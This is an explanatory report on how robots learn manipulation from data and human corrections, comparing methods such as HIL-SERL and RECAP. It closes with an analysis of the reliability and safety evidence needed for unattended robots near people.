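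Robots still need people's help to divide a task into steps. When the researchers told the robot only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then used the recorded instructions to train the model that tells the robot which step to do next. After that, the robot working alone did about as well on five tasks as it had with a live coach, although nobody had teleoperated it through any of them.

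### π0.7 and new arms

Reinforcement learning usually produces a specialist, a policy for one task. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) compares the company's general model with separate specialists for laundry, espresso and boxes. The general model matched each specialist's success rate and was sometimes faster, partly because it learned from recordings of the specialists' own practice. When the researchers left out all the recordings of robots working on their own, including that practice, the model got worse. Reinforcement learning was therefore useful for producing good examples for a general model to learn from.

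Physical Intelligence collected laundry-folding data mostly on small, light arms. It then tested its model π0.7 on folding T-shirts with a robot that had never folded laundry, a pair of UR5e industrial arms that are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. People using the small arms often approached the cloth at an angle, but π0.7 gripped it from straight above with the large arms, which suited those arms better.

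Ten experienced operators also attempted the task by teleoperation. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the model. The operators scored 90.9% and the model 85.6% on a measure that gives credit for partly finished shirts.

This is good evidence that a skill can move between robots, and it counts against the view that these models only memorise. It doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as a person, because the operators were using unfamiliar arms and a person folding by hand would hardly ever fail. The model also had data of the arms doing other tasks, so they weren't entirely new to it. In general, success rates were often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

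Nobody can be sure which tasks were truly new. After a long search, the team found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related data from a public collection. Ai and colleagues argue that generalisation consists of recombining old skills. Where a skill came from makes little difference to a customer, but it matters for forecasting because a robot might do much worse on a task unlike any in the data.

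This degree of transfer is not yet enough for commercial use. Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October 2026, but those developers still have to upload their own data and fine-tune a model for their application (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large vision-language model. The figure comes from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Robots need video paired with their own movements, and in August 2025 the largest such collection made by teleoperation held about one year of data. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

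The 100,000-year figure measures the gap in robot data and is not a serious forecast of how long it will take to close, because the rate of collection is rising quickly. Before the end of 2025, the company Generalist AI reported more than 270,000 hours of manipulation data, or about 31 years. At 31 years of data per year, closing the gap would take over 3,000 years, but if the total grew tenfold every year, it would take three and a half years. Robots may also not need 100,000 years of their own data, since models such as π0.7 start from a vision-language model that can already recognize a shirt.

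Goldberg accepts that learning from data will win eventually, but for now he proposes what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers divide the problem into modules, such as finding the object, planning a path and controlling the motors, so that they can test and repair each one separately. They use geometry and physics wherever they can, and learned models for the rest. Goldberg wants to make robots reliable enough to sell, so that they collect data while they work and gradually take on related tasks, as Ambi's robots did when they moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich set out the wider debate between collecting data and engineering.

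Others doubt that more data will solve the problem. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics called the premise fundamentally flawed. Hurst expects that robots will not do useful work in homes for ten years. At Davos in January, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that no company making humanoid robots knew how to make them smart enough to be useful.

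According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of his Davos talk, LeCun considers language models and vision-language-action models inadequate for physical work, and thinks the industry's present direction won't produce a robot that can clear a dinner table. That example seems too pessimistic, because sorting dishes and rubbish into separate bins is a standard task for Physical Intelligence's robots. LeCun favours world models, which predict what will happen next so that a robot can plan ahead. π0.7 already includes a small one, which generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The pictures made a clear difference in the shirt test and were essential when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what it had seen. LeCun's version predicts an abstract description of the scene rather than a picture, but the two approaches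 are closer than his remarks suggest.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a product at stake. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, Hurst's sells humanoids, LeCun was starting a company, and Physical Intelligence needs customers for its models.

### How far more data goes

*Physical AI* collects much of the evidence on scale. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from October, cites Sartor and Thompson's analysis of 327 papers, which found that robots generally improve as a power law in data, model size and computing power, and faster than language models do on their tasks. If errors follow such a law,

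E = c × D^(−α)

where E is the error rate, D is the amount of data, and c and α are constants. Take α = 0.3 as an illustration. Halving the error rate then requires about ten times as much data, and reducing it from 10% to 1% requires over 2,000 times as much. Steady progress in research can therefore leave a robot a long way from the reliability that a factory wants. The survey found no single value of α that holds across robots and tasks.

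Training on video of people also helps. *EgoScale* (2026) compared models pretrained on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person recordings. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting people's movements by about the same amount, and real robots completed more of their tasks after further training. This result and Figure's test in 30 homes both suggest that Goldberg was too pessimistic about learning from people when he argued that extracting precise hand movements from internet video was too hard for the foreseeable future. However, first-person recordings are easier to learn from than most YouTube videos.

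Making use of all this data may require larger models. Generalist AI found that models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as data increased, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. π0.7 has about five billion parameters, and by November *ScaleVLA* (2026) had gone up to 552 billion.

*Physical AI* also warns that researchers have not established a dependable link between lower prediction error and completing tasks. A model can predict movements to within a millimetre on average and still miss the socket on every attempt. *EgoScale* did find a link, but only in a single set of experiments with five amounts of data.

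The kind of data also matters. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the greatest variety of tasks, the model got much worse at new tasks. Removing a random fifth did far less damage. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told reporters that once a model starts combining its skills in new ways, its abilities grow "more than linearly" with data, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. This can be true even if errors fall slowly. Doubling a robot's skills from 100 to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900, so the number of tasks it can attempt may roughly quadruple while its reliability on each one barely changes.

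*The Curse of Precision* (2026) similarly distinguishes breadth from depth, or precision. Most scaling research aims at breadth, meaning new objects and places. Precision depends on the manipulation data itself, and a robot can generalise very well and still be imprecise. This explains much of the disagreement between Physical Intelligence, whose best evidence is about breadth, and Brooks, whose examples, such as picking up a match, are about fine control. The scaling results make it likely that robots will attempt many more kinds of handwork within a few years, but they are much weaker evidence that robots will soon do this work reliably.

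In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (November 2026), Brooks compared neural networks and reinforcement learning to steam power, which drove one invention after another for about 200 years and then stopped being the best solution to new problems. He doesn't claim to know when this will happen to machine learning, so the comparison is a reason to fund alternatives, but it doesn't show that robot hands have reached a limit.

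### Writing programs instead

A language model that controls a robot by writing code avoids the 69 days of attempts because it doesn't start at random. It looks at the air fryer, guesses how the handle works and writes a program to test the guess. RAX, the system that put a banana in an air fryer, first grasped the handle after 23 scripts rather than 100,000 attempts. The model can also inspect a picture of the result and revise its program, so nobody has to write a reward formula in advance.

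But the model often depends on earlier engineering by people. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models with different sets of ready-made commands. The models succeeded less often as the researchers took away the high-level commands that people had written. With a better system around the models, the researchers achieved close to human reliability on several tasks, in simulation and on real robots. Ready-made commands are much like the modules that Goldberg recommends, so the success of code-writing models partly supports his case.

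Newer work tries to reduce this dependence. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gives every model the same basic robot commands, and the model must work out where objects are and where to grip them. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), models write and improve their own tools.

Writing code doesn't make up for a robot's missing sense of touch, and it makes fast reactions harder. A language model takes seconds or longer to think, while a slipping glass falls in a fraction of a second. The model therefore has to predict how the glass might slip and write a reflex into the program beforehand. Otherwise it can only respond after the glass has fallen and try again, which adds to the computing bill. This is one reason the hardest benchmark tasks took these models about 30 minutes and cost about $115 per success in November.

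The benchmark's simulated version shows that hardware is only part of the problem. On 1 December, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that the leading system on RoboDojo's simulated tasks succeeded about 36% of the time, ahead of entries from OpenAI, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence. Nothing wears out in a simulator and every scene resets automatically, so most of those failures must come from perception, planning or control.

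Saving a program that works, as RAX did, suits a factory, where the same part arrives in the same tray all day. In a home, a towel lies differently every time, so a saved program is useful only if it still works when the towel's position and shape change.

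## How do people help a robot learn?

A robot arm that moved at random would need about 69 days to plug in a lamp for the first time. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, learned to pick up a USB connector and plug it in after two and a half hours of practice, with a person demonstrating the task and correcting its mistakes. A policy that only copied the person succeeded 26% of the time.

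### Why copying goes wrong

A robot that learns by copying people can suffer from what roboticists call compounding error, where one small mistake leads to larger ones. For example, a policy might be trained on two hundred recordings of a person carefully inserting a plug, with the plug approaching the socket head-on in nearly every one. When the robot tries, it drifts two millimetres to the left. It has few examples of a plug in that position, so its next movement is slightly worse. A second later, the plug is pressing against the rim at an angle that appears in none of the recordings.

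Long tasks suffer most. Let ε (epsilon) be the chance that the policy makes a wrong movement in a familiar state, and T the number of movements in the task. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake, so every later movement is wrong too. A mistake on the first movement spoils T movements, one on the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong movements is then at most

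ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

If a robot's policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making its first mistake on any given movement, and every movement after that mistake is also wrong, a task of 100 movements will contain about 0.5 wrong movements on average. A task of 1,000 will contain about 50, so a task ten times as long has about a hundred times as many errors.

In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works like this:

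1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask an expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

After a few rounds, the data include plugs that are two millimetres off, along with the movements that bring them back. Ross and his colleagues proved that the extra errors then grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. Apart from a constant, the bound is

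uεT

Here ε is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, and u is the largest number of wrong movements that a single mistake can lead to if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If recovery takes ten movements and ε is still one in 10,000, the two tasks above will have about 0.1 and 1 wrong movements. But a robot that has smashed a glass can't recover, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than before.

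Step 3 is awkward with a real robot, because it is hard to say exactly how you would have moved an arm you weren't controlling. In a variant called HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), a person watches the robot and takes over when it does badly, and the policy learns to copy these corrections. This is still imitation, so the robot also learns the operator's hesitations and detours.

### HIL-SERL, step by step

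The Berkeley robot learned from the same kind of corrections, but by reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe its training system, HIL-SERL, which appeared in Science Robotics in 2025. It learns one task at a time on a real robot:

1. An operator drives the robot through the task about ten times, which takes around five minutes. This produces some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, and a network learns to tell them apart from the camera images. This success detector then provides the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and otherwise 0.
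2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, while a separate program keeps updating the policy.
4. The operator watches, and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo.
5. As the policy improves, the operator takes over less often and for shorter periods, until the robot needs no help.

The detector is usually right on more than 95% of test examples. Even this accuracy can be too low, because a ten-second attempt produces over a hundred examples, and a single false success would reward the robot for failing. Where necessary, the team collected more images like those the detector had misclassified.

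PPO, the algorithm that taught simulated robots to walk, learns from what its current policy has just done and then needs a new batch. HIL-SERL uses an *off-policy* algorithm, which can also learn from actions chosen by a person or by an older version of the policy. Its critic, Q, predicts the return from taking action a in state s. Training moves this prediction towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the action, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. Suppose a finished insertion earns 1 and γ is 0.99. The push that completes the insertion gets a value close to 1. The movement before it gets about 0.99, and the one ten movements earlier gets about 0.90. Value spreads backwards from the socket in this way, and the policy learns to prefer movements with a high value.

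The program stores human demonstrations and corrections in one buffer, and everything that happens during practice, including the corrections, in another. Each update draws half its examples from each buffer, so the human examples keep their influence even after the robot has made thousands of movements of its own.

The policy improved fastest when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this makes the critic overestimate how well the robot is doing, especially early in training.

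### A hundred out of a hundred

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of every task except the complete assembly of an IKEA shelf, which it tried ten times and completed ten times. For comparison, the team trained policies by HG-DAgger with the same number of demonstrations and a similar number of corrections. For the Jenga and pan tasks, where corrections were impractical, the comparison policies copied 50 and 200 demonstrations. These are eight of the tasks:

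| Task | Training time | Success rate by copying | Seconds per attempt, copying | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fitting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
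| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt on pulleys | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | No figure | No figure |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The robot is faster because the discount factor makes quick successes worth more, whereas a policy trained to copy people isn't rewarded for being faster than they were. The robot also learned to recover from disruptions. When someone forced its gripper open during the dashboard task, it picked the part up again and carried on.

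The team also tested three of the tasks with less human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time with the memory card, never with the dashboard, and always with the pan. The robot therefore needed corrections to do careful fitting reliably, but not to do a quick flip.

A perfect score in 100 trials does not prove that a robot is reliable enough for a warehouse. A 3% failure rate would be far too high there, yet a robot with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tasks were also short and simplified. In several of them the part was already in the gripper, and scripted movements connected the steps of the longer assemblies. The team did not test the policies in unfamiliar surroundings, and the robot had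 to learn each task from scratch.

### RECAP and π∗0.6

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, the method Physical Intelligence used to train specialist models for laundry, coffee and boxes. Making espresso takes minutes, and a shirt lies differently each time. RECAP starts from a vision-language-action model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so the robot makes reasonable attempts before it practises.

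In each round of practice, robots attempt the task many times, sometimes fully autonomously and sometimes with an expert operator who watches and takes over to correct mistakes. People then label each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for each time step, with a large extra penalty at the end of a failed attempt, so at any point in a successful attempt, the return is minus the number of steps remaining.

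A second network, the value function, learns from all these attempts to predict the return from what the cameras show. The training program then checks whether each action did better than expected. It looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second, and calculates the advantage

A = (rewards over those 50 steps) + V(after) − V(before)

where V is the value function's prediction. Say it predicts that a half-folded shirt needs another 3,000 steps, or one minute. If the prediction has dropped to 2,900 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, so the robot has gained a second on the forecast. If the collar slips and the prediction rises to 3,500, the advantage is −550.

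The program turns this number into a label. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the words "Advantage: positive" in the model's input, and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data count as positive. For T-shirts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they raised it so that only about 10% did. They always label human corrections positive. The model learns from both good and bad actions, each with its label, and its prompt contains the positive label when the robot is working. π0.7 later used grades from people in the same way.

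Amin and colleagues say that corrections alone would not have been enough. A person who takes over disrupts the robot's movement, and even experts correct inconsistently and can do little about subtle matters such as overall speed. RECAP therefore uses corrections to fix big mistakes and the robot's own attempts to refine the details.

The robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso without spilling it or dropping the filter holder, 500 seconds to fold a button-up shirt, and 600 seconds to fold, label and stack a cardboard box. Practice more than doubled the model's successes per hour on espresso and on the varied laundry that included the shirt, compared with training only on demonstrations of the task. It also roughly halved the failure rate on both. For boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round of practice but had doubled after the second. The final success rate was above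 90% on everything except the varied laundry, and most box failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and built boxes that a factory used for packaging. This is better evidence of endurance than most robot demonstrations offer. But at one attempt every 200 seconds, a 10% failure rate would mean nearly two spoiled or late coffees an hour.

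In a stricter T-shirt test, where the collar had to face upwards, RECAP raised the robot's success rate to 97%. This result is harder to interpret, because the main text of *π∗0.6* attributes it entirely to reinforcement learning, without any corrections, while the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The ordinary T-shirt task is clearer evidence that the robot can improve without corrections. It used only autonomous attempts, 300 in each of two rounds, and throughput rose by 50%.

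### Other laboratories rerun HIL-SERL

HIL-SERL has done much worse elsewhere. At Tsinghua University, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, ran it on five tasks of their own in order to compare it with a new method. They used the public code, adapted to their robot, and gave every method the same 20 demonstrations. These are the success rates over 60 trials per task:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
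|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Picking up a plug and inserting it | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 95% |

HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, the reverse of what the Berkeley team found. The difficulty of the tasks therefore can't fully explain the low scores, and something about the training must have hurt HIL-SERL in particular.

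Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, suggest a likely cause. When an operator rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the reward spreads back to the movements before the rescue, including the mistake that made it necessary. The critic then gives the mistake too high a value, and the policy repeats it. In their tests on five other tasks, HIL-SERL had an average success rate of 58%, ranging from 10% for an assembly task to 85% for pressing a button. The operator controlled the robot for 47% of its steps on average, so rescues must have been common. Their own method, PACT, looks for where progress began to slip before each takeover and lowers the value of the movements from that point. Its success rate reached 82.5%.

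The operators' technique may have made this worse. At Tsinghua, a person who took over could either hand back control after a brief correction or continue until the task was done, and the Berkeley team warned against repeatedly doing the latter. Training time could be another reason. ReF-HIL took between 18 and 63 minutes to reach 90% success, and if the other methods stopped at about the same point, HIL-SERL trained for less time than it did on most of the Berkeley tasks. Time probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Liu's group trained on the assembly task for 143 minutes.

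Long tasks also make it harder to tell which movements led to the reward. The cable task required one policy to grasp and route two cables in order, whereas the Berkeley team divided its longer assemblies into short pieces. Task length cannot explain the plug result, since the Berkeley robot also picked up its USB connector before inserting it. Finally, both groups were testing a rival to their own method, and researchers may be less able to get the best out of a system they did not build.

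ReF-HIL still combines human corrections with reinforcement learning. It trains a separate critic on successful human experience and uses it to stop the main critic from undervaluing what the person did. It also puts a "fence" around the actions that people have taken in similar states. The policy can look for better actions inside the fence without any penalty for departing from the human example, but training pushes it back if it goes outside. Removing the separate critic cut success at cable routing from 95% to 46.7%. Removing the fence lowered cable-routing success by 18 percentage points but raised success at the gear task from 95% to 100%.

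The general approach looks sound, since several groups have reached high success rates with some version of it. HIL-SERL's perfect scores are weaker evidence, because neither group that reran it came close to them. A laboratory with no method of its own would need to run all the systems on the same tasks to show which is best.

A policy that works perfectly in the room where it was trained may still fail in another. Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantics-to-Contact* that other methods almost always failed when the background or lighting changed. Their system uses a vision-language model to locate the socket, moves the arm close to it, and then hands control to a policy trained by reinforcement learning and human corrections. During training, the system also replaces the background in the wrist cameras' images with random colours and textures, so the policy can't learn to rely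 on a particular tabletop.

### Hands with many fingers

The robots described so far have simple grippers, and a person can correct their movements with a 3D mouse and a button. Taking control of a robot hand with fingers is much harder. Suppose the robot is holding a cup while the operator's gloved hand is open and relaxed. If the robot's hand immediately copies the glove, it drops the cup.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a gesture jump. Their method transfers only the hand movements the operator makes after taking over. The robot's fingers stay where they are until the operator moves, and if the operator bends a finger slightly, the robot's finger bends slightly too. Compared with copying the glove directly, this cut sudden movements at takeover by 99.8% and failed grasps by 87.5%. Policies trained on the resulting corrections also did 19% better, on average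 over three long tasks, than policies trained on the same duration of ordinary teleoperation.

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WHIRL, which handles takeovers in a similar way and trains a robot hand with 16 joints. Random movements of the joints mostly ruin a grasp, so WHIRL learns to adjust the hand through only three patterns of coordinated movement. It adds these adjustments to a policy that has already learned from 15 to 30 demonstrations.

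The operator switches control with a foot pedal, and WHIRL uses each press as a warning. A network learns to predict when the operator is about to take over, and training steers the policy away from those situations, so the robot can learn which grips are bad without dropping the cube many times. With WHIRL, the robot succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at picking up a cube, 29 of 30 with a Lego piece, and 17 of 20 at opening a drawer, putting an object inside and closing it again. A policy that only copied demonstrations succeeded 20, 19 and 7 times. When the task was just to pull the drawer open, the operator was in control for 1.8% of the steps by the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a version without the predictor.

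These results come from one operator and one training run per task and method, with the same objects and layout throughout. The predictor also learns the operator's temperament. A nervous person presses the pedal early, so the robot would learn to avoid situations that a calmer operator would consider safe.

*DexPIE* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts RECAP to a hand with six independently controlled joints. The model is given a number for how good each action was, instead of a positive or negative label, so it can distinguish slightly helpful movements from very helpful ones. When an attempt fails, the researchers return the scene to the same stage and have the operator step in before the point of failure, which gives the critic a bad attempt and a good one to compare. Starting some attempts halfway through a task raised success at opening a box and putting a sweet inside from 74%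 to 82%.

Across three tasks, one round of this practice raised the success rate by about 37 percentage points over imitation. DexPIE also beat a version that used RECAP's two labels and the same training data. But none of the DexPIE or WHIRL tasks involved turning an object between the fingers, so neither result is much evidence about the finest handwork.

### Minutes of help per task

Measured in human time, these methods are cheap for a single short task. Liu and colleagues report both the length of each training run and the share of steps that the operator controlled. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how long the person was actually steering:

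| Method | Demonstrations | Practice per task | Time the person spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL at Berkeley | 20 to 30 | 1 to 2.5 hours, but 6 for the timing belt | Fell to zero by the end |
| HIL-SERL, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 20 | 81 minutes on average | About 40 minutes |
| PACT | 20 | 63 minutes on average | About 24 minutes |
| ReF-HIL | 20 | 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success | Fell to zero for the plug |
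| DexPIE | 30 to 43 | 18 minutes on average | Part of the 18 minutes |
| RECAP, espresso | Tens of thousands of hours for all tasks, plus some for espresso | 843 attempts, or about 47 hours | Part of about 24 hours |

The RECAP figures assume that each attempt lasted 200 seconds, the time limit in the espresso test. Operators made corrections in 429 of the 843 attempts, which gives the 24 hours. If each attempt lasted the full time limit for its task, the attempts with corrections would take about 40 hours for laundry (287 attempts) and about 120 hours for boxes (720 attempts).

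The time an operator spends steering the robot understates the human work involved. The operator also has to watch while the robot is doing well, since nobody knows in advance when it will fail. If each demonstration lasted 32 seconds, as in one of DexPIE's tests, recording them took about 20 minutes per task, slightly longer than the practice. Someone also has to reset the scene, unless a script can do it.

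An hour or two of a person's time is very little for a robot that will insert the same memory card all year. A home robot would need similar help with every new chore, and perhaps again when the family moved house. RECAP spreads part of this work over many tasks by starting from a general model, but it still needed days of attempts to make one kind of coffee reliably.

### The people who hold the controllers

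A research experiment may need only one or two operators. One person made all of WHIRL's corrections, and two people tested takeovers for *Hand-in-the-Loop*. Operators need judgement as well as steady hands. Under a strict rule, WHIRL's operator took over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or lose the object, and returned control as soon as the danger had passed. DexPIE's operators must match their own wrist and fingers to the robot's before they take control.

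Training a general model takes many more hours. *π∗0.6* lists 15 of its authors under data collection and operations. It separately thanks the company's robot operators, who also ran evaluations and filmed the robots, and the technicians who repaired the machines. Some operators are highly practised, including the ten whose shirt folding was compared with π0.7's.

A full-time employee who spent 1,800 hours a year recording demonstrations would need 11 years to produce 20,000 hours. Generalist AI's 270,000 hours would take 150 employees one year. At an assumed labour cost of $30 an hour, the smaller collection would cost $600,000 and the larger one about $8 million, excluding robots, repairs and unusable recordings. A well-funded company could afford ten times as much, so wages alone are unlikely to stop these collections from growing.

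People's work also changes as the robots improve. Once Physical Intelligence's robot folded T-shirts nearly as fast as the expert who had trained it, operators found it hard to correct, and the company used only the robot's unassisted attempts for that task. People still had to judge the folded shirts and prepare the next ones.

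## How reliable must a robot be to work near people unattended?

A warehouse robot may be reliable enough to leave alone if it drops one item in 1,000, but it is too dangerous to use near people if it seriously hurts someone once in 1,000 hours. Engineers commonly aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours for the equipment that protects people from machines. Developers often test a learned policy on a few hundred attempts at most, too few to show that it meets that standard, so robots that work beside people mostly rely on separate and much simpler safety systems. Driverless taxis do depend on learned software for safety, and it took hundreds of millions of miles on public roads to gather good evidence of how safe they are.

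### Failures per shift

At 120 picks an hour, small differences in the success rate determine whether somebody has to stay close by:

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Failures per eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4.8 | 38 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.12 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 0.012 | 1 every ten shifts |

The humanoid that moved metal brackets for Mercedes-Benz succeeded 96% of the time, so at the pace it worked, it would need help about every 12 minutes.

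Long tasks need much higher reliability at each step. If a task has k steps and each one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability pᵏ. With twenty steps at 99% each, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), so the robot fails nearly one task in five. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

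Retries help a great deal. If the robot can retry each failed step once, and the retry also works 99% of the time, each step succeeds 99.99% of the time and the whole task 99.8%. But the robot has to notice that it failed and be able to undo the failure, which it can do if it dropped a towel but not if it broke a glass.

### Failures that stop work and failures that injure

The success rate is a poor measure of safety. A robot that freezes on every tenth pick is useless but harmless, while one that completes 9,999 picks in 10,000 might swing its arm at full speed through a walkway on the one it fails. A robot can also injure someone during a successful pick if a hand is between the gripper and the shelf.

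Traditional industrial robots are dangerous in this way because most of them repeat their movements whether or not anyone is there. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 deaths involving robots in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). Most of the robots were fixed in place and struck someone while moving under their own power, often during maintenance. That is fewer than two deaths a year, but largely because fences keep people away from robots. The record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if robots worked among people without fences.

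### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes n attempts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this rule, the Berkeley robot's 100 trials without a failure could not rule out a failure rate as high as 3%. To show that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a developer needs 3,000 successes in a row, which is quite practical because it takes 25 hours at 120 picks an hour.

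For rare accidents, the same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a robot causes fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a developer needs three million hours without one. A single robot running day and night would take 342 years, and a thousand would take 125 days. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the developer changes the policy in a way that could affect safety. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match the work, so a clean record in an empty laboratory is very weak evidence that a robot is safe in a corridor with children in it.

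### 108 motors without a fence

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes learned policies on a working production line in unusual detail. The researchers work for Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, and tested the policies at its factory in Pohang. A two-armed robot picked up a motor, pushed three flexible cables into holes with 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres to spare, and soldered each one. Skilled workers had done this by hand, although the rest of the line was already automated.

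The robot finished 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes with no fence around it. That excludes three stoppages, one caused by a jam in the solder feeder and two by the operator forgetting to load cables. Each motor took 159 seconds on average, not counting pauses for safety, compared with 141 seconds for an experienced worker.

The published pass rate of 99.4% is per cable. Each of the 108 motors had three cables, and two of the 324 cables came loose. Both were black cables, and each motor has only one of those, so two motors were faulty and 98.1% were sound. With two failures in n attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6.3/n, compared with 3/n for no failures, so the true rate could be as high as 1.9% per cable. At that rate, nearly 6% of motors would have a fault.

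The robot did not detect either failure. Each time, the cable caught on the edge of its hole, bent, and then snapped in. It briefly looked fully inserted while still vibrating, so the robot's success detector ended the step too early. An operator found both faults during routine inspection and took about 47 seconds to repair each.

After the run, the team made the robot recheck each insertion for half a second and added detectors for other problems, such as missing cables. In later tests, the detector for bad solder joints detected only 78% of them, so Kim and colleagues still want people to inspect the motors. An operator already comes every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload the station, so the robot could work without constant attention. But nobody has shown that it could work a whole shift alone.

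The robot's reliability came partly from how little it had to learn. An ordinary program ran the sequence and the repeatable movements, while learned policies handled only grasping the motor, inserting the cables and positioning the soldering iron. The developers needed less than 20 minutes of recordings for each of these three tasks. They also tried the Berkeley team's approach of reinforcement learning with human corrections, but the policy often settled on poor solutions, and practice repeatedly damaged cable tips and the soldering iron. A version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained further on the same small amount of data, also did worse than the final system.

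Five hours is very little evidence of safety. Even if the robot never touched anyone in that time, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its rate of dangerous failures at one every 1.7 hours.

### One dangerous failure in a million hours

Safety engineers seldom try to run a machine for three million hours. They calculate how often its protective functions will fail, using the known failure rates of the parts. The standard ISO 13849 grades each such function, for example an emergency stop, by performance level:

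| Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
| c | About 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10 million to 100 million hours |

A dangerous failure means that the stop would not work if someone needed it. Such a failure need not hurt anyone, since most of the time nobody is in the way. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, required level d for most protective functions.

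Engineers can reach level d with fairly ordinary parts by using two of them. Say an emergency stop has two separate channels, either of which can stop the robot. Each fails about once in 10,000 hours, and an automatic test every 24 hours finds any failure. The stop is lost only if both channels fail between two tests, which happens at a rate of roughly

(1/10,000)² × 24 = 0.00000024 per hour

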